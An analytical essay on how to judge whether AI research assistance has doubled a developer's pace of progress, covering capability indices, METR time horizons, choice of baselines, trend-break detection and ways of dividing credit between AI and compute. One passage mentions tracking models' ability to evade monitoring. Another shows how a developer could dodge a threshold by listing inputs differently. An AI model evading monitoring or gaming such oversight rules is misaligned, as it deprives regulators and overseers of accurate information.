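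Capability estimates become less certain as a benchmark saturates. A one-point error in a score of 50 percent changes the estimate by 0.02, but the same error at 95 percent changes it by about 0.1, or more than two months of progress at the usual pace. At 99 percent, one more point would imply infinite capability. Benchmark answer keys contain mistakes, so errors of this size are common.

Adding a very hard benchmark doesn't immediately help. If nearly every model scores close to zero on it, the results don't show whether it is hard or almost impossible. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The best model's position therefore depends on the few benchmarks where its score is mid-range. If there are only three of these and one happens to suit the model, that alone can noticeably raise its index score.

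The measured gain also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves gives it about twice the weight, even though no model's abilities have changed. A rule would have to name the benchmarks and weights in advance, but also allow someone to add harder tests as the old ones saturate.

It is harder to tell whether a unit at the top of the scale represents the same improvement as a unit at the bottom. The S-shaped curve is a convenient assumption, and a different curve could stretch the upper part of the scale and still fit the scores reasonably well, which would make recent progress look faster. Mowshowitz reports that METR used the ECI when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so that result depends partly on this assumption. There is some reason to trust the scale, because capability on it rises in a fairly straight line over time and with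 the logarithm of training compute, even though the method uses neither dates nor compute.

Ho and colleagues also used their index to estimate algorithmic efficiency, by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. They concluded that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. So an index can rank finished models fairly well without giving a usable figure for effective compute.

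### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's capability in hours instead of abstract units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs each model on them, typically about eight times per task. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. If that horizon is ten hours, the model succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours, though the model usually works much faster.

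In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

METR had needed the new tasks because the old set was running out of tasks hard enough to test newer models. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had measured human times for only 5 of them. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Technical choices also began to affect the estimates more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent,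 while those of older models changed less.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. It found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results support a rule about the pace of progress over several years much better than a rule that depends on one new model.

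Even when a time horizon is measured accurately, equal increases in it can represent different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with human time above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because some earlier doublings required less improvement than later ones, capability can be accelerating even when the doubling time is steady.

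### One model, four results

Suppose a developer releases a model six months after its predecessor. The new model uses the same pretrained network but has had far more reinforcement learning on programming and research tasks. The figures below are invented.

| Yardstick | Old model | New model | Usual gain in six months | Gain compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, from pretraining loss | 1 | 1 | 3 times | None |
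| General index | 100 | 106 | 5 points | 1.2 times |
| Time horizon on software tasks | 4 hours | 32 hours | 1.5 doublings | 2 times |
| Research projects done well, out of 100 | 5 | 35 | 5 more | 6 times |

If the threshold is double the usual pace, the developer is well below it on effective compute and on the index, exactly at it on time horizon, and far above it on research projects. The result also depends on the unit, since the gain in time horizon is nearly four times the usual gain when counted in hours instead of doublings.

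Measurement error could also change the result. If the new horizon were as uncertain as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, it could lie between about 14 and 176 hours. The gain would be between 1.2 and 3.6 times the usual one, so the developer and a critic could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same test.

### Whether an index can miss a gain in research skill

The feedback loop depends on how good models are at AI research, which is a small part of what a general index covers. Suppose an index weights 40 benchmarks equally, and two of them test AI research. A new model improves on those two by two years' worth of normal progress and stays the same on the other 38. The index rises by about a twentieth of that, or five weeks' worth, which ordinary noise could easily hide.

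So far, models' skills have mostly improved together. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. However, developers were trying to improve those models in many ways at once, so the pattern is weak evidence about a model that a company trains specifically to do its own research and never sells. Even among public models, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general scores predicted and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

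An index can also exaggerate research ability. Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, and many benchmarks consist of such problems because they can be graded automatically. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the speedup might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Choosing what to study next is one of those tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

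Figures from inside the companies also make a general index a doubtful substitute for a test of research skill. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by models' ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google found on their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the implied horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap may arise because everyday work is messier than a benchmark and harder to time, so the models are not necessarily 33 times worse at research than their scores suggest.

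If better research skill speeds up development, later models will improve more broadly and the index will eventually rise, but by then the developer will have been using the stronger research model for months. According to oaoage, Anthropic now favours separately tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and AI's effect on the speed of research. Separate tracking would make a narrow gain easier to spot, but it would also require tests of open-ended research that experts have to mark by hand. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

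## Deciding what counts as an abnormally large jump

Models improve every year with or without AI research assistance, so a threshold has to separate an abnormal gain from an ordinary one. Most of the thresholds described so far are a multiple, between two and five, of a baseline rate of progress that counts as normal. Assessors who agree on the multiple can still disagree about whether a developer has crossed the threshold, because they may choose different baselines or draw different trend lines through the same scores.

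### Doubling a rate that compounds

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so doubling its rate of growth means squaring the yearly factor. In an example from a footnote to Anthropic's policy, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of growth into one, for 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Growth of 18-fold, twice the normal factor, would be only about a third faster than normal.

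Normally, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that pace would give two normal years' growth in one, or 81-fold. If physical compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency must grow 81 / 3 = 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

The required speedup in methods is slightly smaller with the figures behind Anthropic's old 35-fold estimate. Physical compute grew 4.2-fold a year, and better algorithms and post-training together contributed a factor of 8.4. If compute kept growing at that rate, doubling the overall pace would require algorithms and post-training to contribute a factor of nearly 300, which is about 2.7 times their usual pace. Cotra gives a similar range of 2.5 to 3. An assessor who mistook a doubling of software progress for a doubling of overall progress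 would therefore conclude too early that the threshold had been crossed. In the threefold example, doubling software progress would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast as normal.

Scores on a capability index rise roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so a doubled pace means twice as many points a year, provided that points are the same size across the scale. The essay *General capability* casts doubt on that assumption and compares the points to IQ points. For time horizons, a doubled pace means twice as many doublings a year, because even a steady trend would look like an acceleration if counted in hours.

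### Which pace to compare with

A fixed baseline is the pace of progress over a set past period, such as the 2018–24 average in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. A moving baseline is the pace over the last year or two, updated regularly by the assessor. A modelled baseline is an estimate of how fast the developer would be progressing now without AI research assistance. The figures below are invented and are in index points a year. They start from a year in which people made 10 points of progress without AI assistance, and the limit is always double the baseline.

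| Year | Actual pace | Limit, fixed baseline | Limit, moving baseline | Estimated pace without AI | Limit, modelled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 | 34 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 56 | 6 | 12 |

The developer crosses the modelled limit in the first year and the fixed limit in the second. It never crosses the moving limit, even though its pace has more than quadrupled. Each year's baseline already includes the previous year's help from AI, so the permitted pace keeps rising. A developer can therefore speed up indefinitely as long as its pace takes more than a year to double. An advantage of a moving baseline is that it compares recent models that have taken much the same tests. It could help to catch a sudden break, but it is poor at detecting a feedback loop that builds up gradually.

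A fixed baseline doesn't drift like this, but it becomes outdated as other inputs change. Suppose growth in training compute slows from 4.2-fold a year to twofold because chips are scarce. To reach double the old overall pace, methods would have to improve three times as fast as they used to, rather than 2.7 times. If compute growth instead rose to tenfold a year, methods would only have to improve 2.3 times as fast. The same threshold therefore allows more help from AI in a chip shortage than in a boom. Old baselines also rest on weaker data. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain, because few of the tests in the index have been run on those models.

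The modelled baseline comes closest to what the rule is meant to measure. It can account for both chip supply and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But nobody can observe it, and small disagreements about it can change the outcome. In the first year of the table, an estimate of 8 points without AI puts the developer over the limit, but an estimate of 9 would put it under.

Anthropic's current policy combines a modelled baseline with a historical one, so in practice the limit is twice whichever is higher. In the table, the historical baseline is higher, so the crossing comes in the second year. If the developer had bought enough chips for its staff to gain 15 points a year without AI assistance, the limit would be 30, and a pace of 28 would not cross it. This keeps a large chip purchase from triggering the threshold. The two conditions protect against false alarms but not missed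 crossings.

METR's estimate for Anthropic shows that whether a jump crosses the threshold can depend on how much AI had already contributed in the baseline period. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 until then, and found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But if AI had supplied even a tenth of the progress in the baseline period, the recent pace would be about 2.1 times the unaided one, putting it over the threshold instead of just under. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and did so four days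 before the company declared that it had.

### How to find a break in a trend

Most accelerations don't come with a known starting date, so an assessor has to estimate the date and the two rates together. A common method is to fit two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*).

Here *y* is the best index score so far, *t* is time and *τ* is the date of the break. Before the break, the last term is zero and the score rises at *b* points a year. Afterwards it rises at *b* + *c* points a year. The slope ratio is (*b* + *c*)/*b*, so a ratio of 2 means the score rises twice as fast after the break.

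Epoch AI applied this method to 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, using only the 17 that had set a new record. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted a pair of lines to those 17 points. It then chose the date with the smallest total squared error, which was April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

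Epoch AI calculated error bars by repeating the analysis on many resampled versions of the data, in which some models appear twice and others drop out. In the middle 90 percent of the results, the slope ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. There are so few record-setting models that adding or removing one or two can change the result considerably.

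Any set of points has some best breakpoint, even if the true trend is a straight line. Epoch AI therefore checked whether two lines fit the data enough better than one to justify the extra complexity. They did in 90 percent of the resampled datasets by one standard criterion, and in about 80 percent by a stricter one. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve. If progress follows such a curve, there is no break, and the ratio of the two slopes depends on which years the analyst includes.

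A rule would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reports. If the rule uses the central estimate, Anthropic's pace was just short of double. If a regulator has to be confident that the pace has doubled, Anthropic was well below the threshold, because the interval starts at 1.5. If the developer has to show that its pace has not doubled, Anthropic would fail to do so, because the interval extends well past 2. The choice among these standards could matter more than the choice between a threshold of 2 and one of 2.5.

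### How soon an acceleration shows up

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a two-line fit can detect a doubling in the rate of progress. They generated artificial benchmark scores for models whose progress suddenly sped up, then checked when the ratio of the two slopes passed a set level. When noise was moderate and all models sped up together, the method detected a doubling within two to three months.

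Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the moderate level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method found a fourfold speedup only slightly sooner than a twofold one. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. This is a disadvantage for a regulator watching the whole industry, since AI research assistance may speed up one company long before the others.

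The method also produced many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a regulator reviewed ten developers and only one had really sped up, the method would flag three or four of the other nine on average, so most of its alarms would be false even if it caught the real case. Ho and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate further, and suggest that better statistical methods might reduce the error rate. The method would be hard to defend as a trigger for automatic penalties. A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real acceleration.

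### Whether progress has sped up since 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran their method on real scores and, like Epoch AI, found a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year on the paper's scale before the break and 0.69 a year after it. The ratio of the two slopes, 1.95, was just below the 2 they had required for a detection. Epoch AI found a similar ratio, 1.85, but both analyses use largely the same benchmark data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

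Time horizons provide a partly separate check. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4 during 2024, a speedup of 75 percent. Epoch AI used the same kind of data and estimated a speedup of 40 percent, starting in October 2024. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would mean growth nearly twice as fast as the 7-month doubling it had found for 2019 to 2025. But METR has since changed its tasks, and it found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included.

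In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve only to earlier data, then compared the curve's predictions with the scores of models released over the next six months. This makes it harder for a flexible curve to do well just by fitting noise. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, a single straight line did clearly worse than the best alternatives. The best fit overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast.

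The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on this measure continued in a straight line. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend. The evidence for a speedup since 2024 is strong for mathematics and programming and much weaker for other kinds of work.

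Every model that set a record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and coding agents were then too weak to explain why the pace of progress nearly doubled across the industry. So a change in method can produce a speedup of that size without much help from AI. A regulator who relied only on the slope ratio, with a threshold slightly below 2, would have wrongly attributed the speedup to AI research assistance.

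The same explanation may apply to Anthropic's more recent acceleration. In a comment on METR's report, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in public scores. If AI assistance had caused a second industry-wide doubling, the best models should now be improving at about four times the original pace. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. To nostalgebraist, this suggests that Anthropic just started training reasoning models at scale later than OpenAI.

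The size of the jump also depends on which developers' earlier models form the baseline. Bot Mutiny reports that the slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A late start on reasoning models would also fit the timing, but this hypothesis rests on sparse public data. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause, so outsiders cannot properly weigh that explanation against a late start.

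### A one-off jump or a steeper slope

A developer can also make a large one-time gain, for example by training a much larger model than usual, and then continue at its old pace. For the first few releases, this can look just like a lasting acceleration. In the invented example below, the old trend is 10 points a year. One developer gains an extra 5 points with its first new model and then returns to the old pace, while another permanently doubles its pace.

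| Months | Old trend | One-off jump of 5 points | Doubled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 107.5 | 105 |
| 6 | 105 | 110 | 110 |
| 12 | 110 | 115 | 120 |
| 24 | 120 | 125 | 140 |

After three months, the developer with the one-off jump seems to be progressing at three times the normal rate, faster than the developer that has really accelerated. At six months, both have a score of 110 and have averaged twice the normal rate. The average for the developer with the jump then falls to 1.5 times normal after one year and 1.25 times after two, while the other developer's average stays at twice normal.

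Measurement error makes the wait longer. Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its index, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. That range is wider than the 5-point gap between the two developers after a year, so a regulator would need scores from several models to tell the two apart.

An analyst can allow for a jump by letting the second line start higher than the first one ended. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's scores this way, with a jump at the first Mythos model and a new slope after it. The new slope is 1.63 times the earlier one, and the lines match the points quite well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but dprkay's version has both a jump and a change in slope, and its slope ratio is clearly below 2.

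Whether to count a single jump or a sustained faster pace depends on what the threshold is for. A jump of 5 points can give a model dangerous abilities even if later progress is slow, so a cap on capability should include it. A feedback loop would show up as a slope that stays steep or keeps getting steeper. A threshold meant to detect the loop could therefore leave out the jump itself and measure the pace over the next three or four models. But a developer that really had doubled its pace would be using those models in its research while the regulator waited.

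## Why the inputs to progress have no unique shares

An assessor who is sure that a developer's pace has more than doubled still has to work out how much of the increase came from AI. In the year that a company's AI tools improve, it usually also buys chips and hires people, and each change makes the others more useful. Extra chips, for example, help more when the company has plenty of ideas to test. When inputs interact like this, there is no single correct way to divide the gain among them.

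### A tripling and a doubling

Suppose AI triples a developer's effective research labour, so that its staff get as much done as three times as many people would without AI. Meanwhile, the developer doubles the compute it uses for experiments. Labour (*L*), compute (*K*) and the pace of progress all start at 1, and the pace is the harmonic mean of the two inputs:

pace = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*).

With AI alone, the pace rises to 2 / (1/3 + 1) = 1.5. With the extra compute alone, it rises to 2 / (1 + 1/2) = 1.33. With both, it rises to 2 / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2.4. If the threshold is a doubling, the developer has crossed it, though neither change would have been enough alone.

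The total gain is 1.4. An assessor who adds AI first finds that it raises the pace from 1 to 1.5, a contribution of 0.5, or 36 percent of the gain. An assessor who adds the compute first finds that AI raises the pace from 1.33 to 2.4, a contribution of 1.07, or 76 percent. AI contributes more in the second calculation because it has more compute to work with. If a rule let AI add at most 1 to the pace, the developer would comply by the first calculation but not the second. Better records wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both assessors already agree on all four paces.

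One compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its players. It averages each input's added contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. AI's value is (0.5 + 1.07) / 2 = 0.78 and compute's is (0.33 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.62. These add up to 1.4, and AI's share is 56 percent.

Researchers already divide AI progress this way. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used Shapley values because their model was nonlinear and its coefficients could not be read directly as shares. They credited 25 to 70 percent of the gains in image recognition to better algorithms, 30 to 55 percent to compute and 10 to 30 percent to data. Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to language models and found that compute had contributed more than algorithms.

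Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only division that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as adding up to the total and giving nothing to an input that never helps. This is useful to a lawmaker because assessors who agreed on the four paces would also agree on AI's share. But taking AI away would lower the developer's pace by 1.07 with the new chips and by 0.5 with only the old ones, and no change the developer could make would have an effect of 0.78, the share the Shapley value gives to AI.

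The result also depends on how the assessor lists the inputs. Suppose the assessor counts the new chips and the building that houses them as two inputs, each useless without the other. The inputs can then be added in six orders instead of two, and AI's average contribution falls to 0.69, or 49 percent of the gain. If the rule applied only when AI caused most of the gain, the developer could avoid it by listing the chips and the building separately.

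The Shapley value gives AI and compute half the credit each for crossing the threshold, since the developer needed both. The split would be the same if AI had multiplied labour by a hundred, because without the extra compute the pace would still have reached only 1.98.

### When the order stops mattering

How much the order matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Economists often use this formula, in which *γ* is the weight on compute:

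pace = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. An elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights gives the harmonic mean. The table applies other elasticities to the same tripling of labour and doubling of compute, again with equal weights.

| Elasticity | How the inputs combine | AI alone | Compute alone | Both | AI's gain if added first | AI's gain if added last |
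|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Ordinary average | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 1.73 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0 | Whichever is smaller | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the inputs replace each other perfectly, AI adds 1 in either order and the whole problem disappears.

An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas case, where pace = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). AI then multiplies the pace by 1.73 whether it is added first or last. Its contribution in points still depends on the order, but in logarithms the two contributions add up, and AI's share is 61 percent. A rule that limited how many times faster AI could make progress would therefore give the same result in either order.

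That answer still depends on the weights. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put the weight on compute at about 0.67, because they guessed that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 percent more of that input. With a weight of 0.67, AI's share falls from 61 to 44 percent. As the weight goes from 0.59 to 0.75, AI's share goes from 52 to 35 percent.

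With an elasticity of zero, each input is a strict bottleneck on the other. Tripling labour achieves nothing without more compute, and doubling compute achieves nothing without more labour. Doing both doubles the pace, with a third of the enlarged workforce idle for lack of compute. Either input can therefore be credited with all of the gain or none of it.

The pace with both changes is nearly the same in the first three rows, between 2.4 and 2.5. Even an assessor who knew exactly how much labour and compute had grown and measured the pace perfectly would struggle to tell which of these cases applied.

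### Can researchers replace chips?

The most direct attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They reasoned that if chips can easily replace researchers, a company will shift heavily towards chips when chips get cheaper relative to wages. For a company that keeps its costs down,

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

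where *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period in which compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

However, researchers may need to run experiments close in size to the leading models, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could afford. A unit of compute had become cheaper, but the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. This measure gave an estimate for *σ* of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which represents a strict bottleneck. In the worked example, AI alone would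 raise the pace to 1.9 with the higher estimate and leave it at 1 with the lower.

Neither estimate is reliable. If the simpler model were right, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The higher estimate also fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu priced compute another way. The near-zero estimate, however, depends on poor data. Their only figure for research compute came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

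Later work has not settled the matter. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, called their earlier findings inconclusive. Models of AI research mostly assume a value for the elasticity. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set the elasticity between compute and scientists at 1 and then tested alternatives. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves experimental compute for future work.

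A passage from Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, because there was no good estimate for AI. Small differences in this elasticity matter a great deal. With equal weights and fixed compute, even unlimited research labour could raise the pace of progress only twofold at an elasticity of 0.5, but fivefold at 0.7 and about 30-fold at 0.83.

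Indirect evidence suggests that the inputs are complements. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of their estimated efficiency gains, measured in logarithms, to the transformer and a better balance between network size and training text. The benefit of both changes grows with scale, so the value of even a known idea depends on how much compute the developer has.

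An experiment could give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a cheaper alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from an elasticity of 1, since with equal weights, doubling one input raises the pace by 33 percent in the first case and 41 percent in the second.

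### Genes, cigarettes and economic growth

Geneticists ran into the same problem when they tried to divide human traits between genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974; reprint 2006), Richard Lewontin imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. But when one man only mixes mortar for the other to lay bricks with, comparing the volumes of the two materials is an absurd way to divide the credit. The first row of the table corresponds to the two bricklayers, and the last row to the bricklayer and mortar-mixer.

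Geneticists had tried to avoid the difficulty by asking how much of the variation between people came from variation in their genes. Lewontin objected that this is a different question, whose answer depends on the particular population. Suppose two developers have both tripled their research labour with AI, but only one has doubled its compute. Their paces are 1.5 and 2.4, and compute explains all of the difference. Both would slow down without AI, but a regulator who compared companies that all used similar AI tools could easily conclude that AI did nothing.

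Lewontin thought researchers should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for AI research is a list of the pace of progress with AI alone, with extra compute alone, with both and with neither. This list shows what would happen if one input changed, without dividing progress into shares.

Epidemiologists can describe such causes without assigning them shares. *Educational note*, an introduction to types of causes, recounts that in 1976 Kenneth Rothman described a disease as the result of component causes that together are sufficient to produce it. A lamp, for example, needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. Removing any one of them puts out the light, so each of the five is fully responsible, and *The causal pie model* calls this "500% causality".

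*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people a year. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, 9 of the 12 cases would not occur without smoking and 8 would not occur without alcohol, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of cases and alcohol for 67 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because many cases need both causes. Likewise, in the harmonic-mean example, removing AI would eliminate 76 percent of the gain and removing the extra compute would eliminate 64 percent, for a total of 140 percent.

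These cancer rates multiply, since 3 × 4 = 12, so this is a Cobb-Douglas case. In logarithms, smoking's share is 56 percent and alcohol's is 44 percent, which add up to 100. But a health ministry estimating how many cases it could prevent by ending smoking would still need the 75 percent figure. Shares that add up to 100 percent may therefore be the wrong figures to use even where they exist.

Economists face a similar problem in growth accounting, where they divide a country's growth between labour, capital and a remainder:

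growth in output = (labour's share × growth in labour) + (capital's share × growth in capital) + remainder.

Growth accounting uses each input's share of cost to work out how much growth it explains, and economists usually read the remainder as better technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that researchers typically estimate algorithmic progress the same way, as the gain in capability that training compute doesn't explain. The remainder contains everything that wasn't measured, so attributing all of it to AI would credit AI with people's ideas too.

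If an accountant instead measures AI as part of labour, the weights change. In the harmonic-mean example, 1 percent more labour initially raises the pace by 0.5 percent, but by only 0.25 percent once AI has tripled labour and compute has become scarce. Measured in logarithms, AI's share of the growth is 46 percent if all of the AI help arrives before the chips, 67 percent if the chips arrive first, and 56 percent if both grow steadily together. Following the actual sequence of events gives a single answer, but two developers that started and finished in the same place could get different shares only because their AI help and chips arrived at different times.

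The accountant would also need to know what companies spend on running AI for research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on this. The weight may be changing very quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Removing AI and keeping the compute

A defender of the threshold can reply that a regulator doesn't need shares. The rule could define AI's contribution as how much the pace would fall without AI if staff, compute and data stayed the same. In the harmonic-mean example, this is 1.07. It wouldn't matter that a similar test for compute would count some of the same gain again, just as a health ministry can act on the 75 percent figure for smoking without subtracting the cases that also involve alcohol. When causes combine, courts often start by asking similarly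 whether the harm would have happened without a given cause.

This is a good answer to the objection that AI has no unique share, but it doesn't avoid the dispute about elasticity. AI's gain when added last is between 1 and 1.07 in every row of the earlier table partly because labour and compute happened to grow by similar amounts. If compute had grown tenfold, removing AI would lower the pace by 1 if the inputs replaced each other perfectly, and by 2.8 if the harmonic mean applied. The developer would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as without AI in the first case and 2.5 times as fast in the second, so a regulator with a threshold of 2 would still have to know which case was right.

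The test also credits AI with all the progress that AI and compute achieve only together. Suppose the pace of progress is the harmonic mean of research labour and compute, and AI keeps research labour at three times its old level while the developer buys more chips. With the original compute, the developer progresses 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. The ratio rises to 1.8 with double the compute and 2.1 with four times the compute. The developer can therefore cross a threshold of 2 by building a data centre, without improving its AI. Anthropic's current policy, which compares the actual pace with both a past pace and an estimated pace without AI, would not prevent this when the inputs are complements. The result is defensible, since AI does speed up research more when it has more chips to work with, but it might reasonably surprise a company.

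"The same compute" is ambiguous too, because AI assistants run on chips. Suppose the developer has 2 units of compute for experiments and 0.5 for running its AI. If the AI disappeared, those 0.5 units could sit idle or run more experiments. The developer would surely use them, and might also change its hiring and purchases. The table shows how AI's contribution to the pace of 2.4 varies with how we assume the developer would respond. The responses are invented, and all the calculations use the harmonic mean.

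| What the developer does without AI | Labour | Compute for experiments | Pace | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the AI's chips idle | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| Uses the AI's chips for experiments | 1 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 0.97 |
| Leaves the chips idle but hires half as many people again | 1.5 | 2 | 1.71 | 0.69 |
| Never buys the extra compute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

If AI may add at most 1 to the pace, the developer breaks the rule only in the first and last rows.

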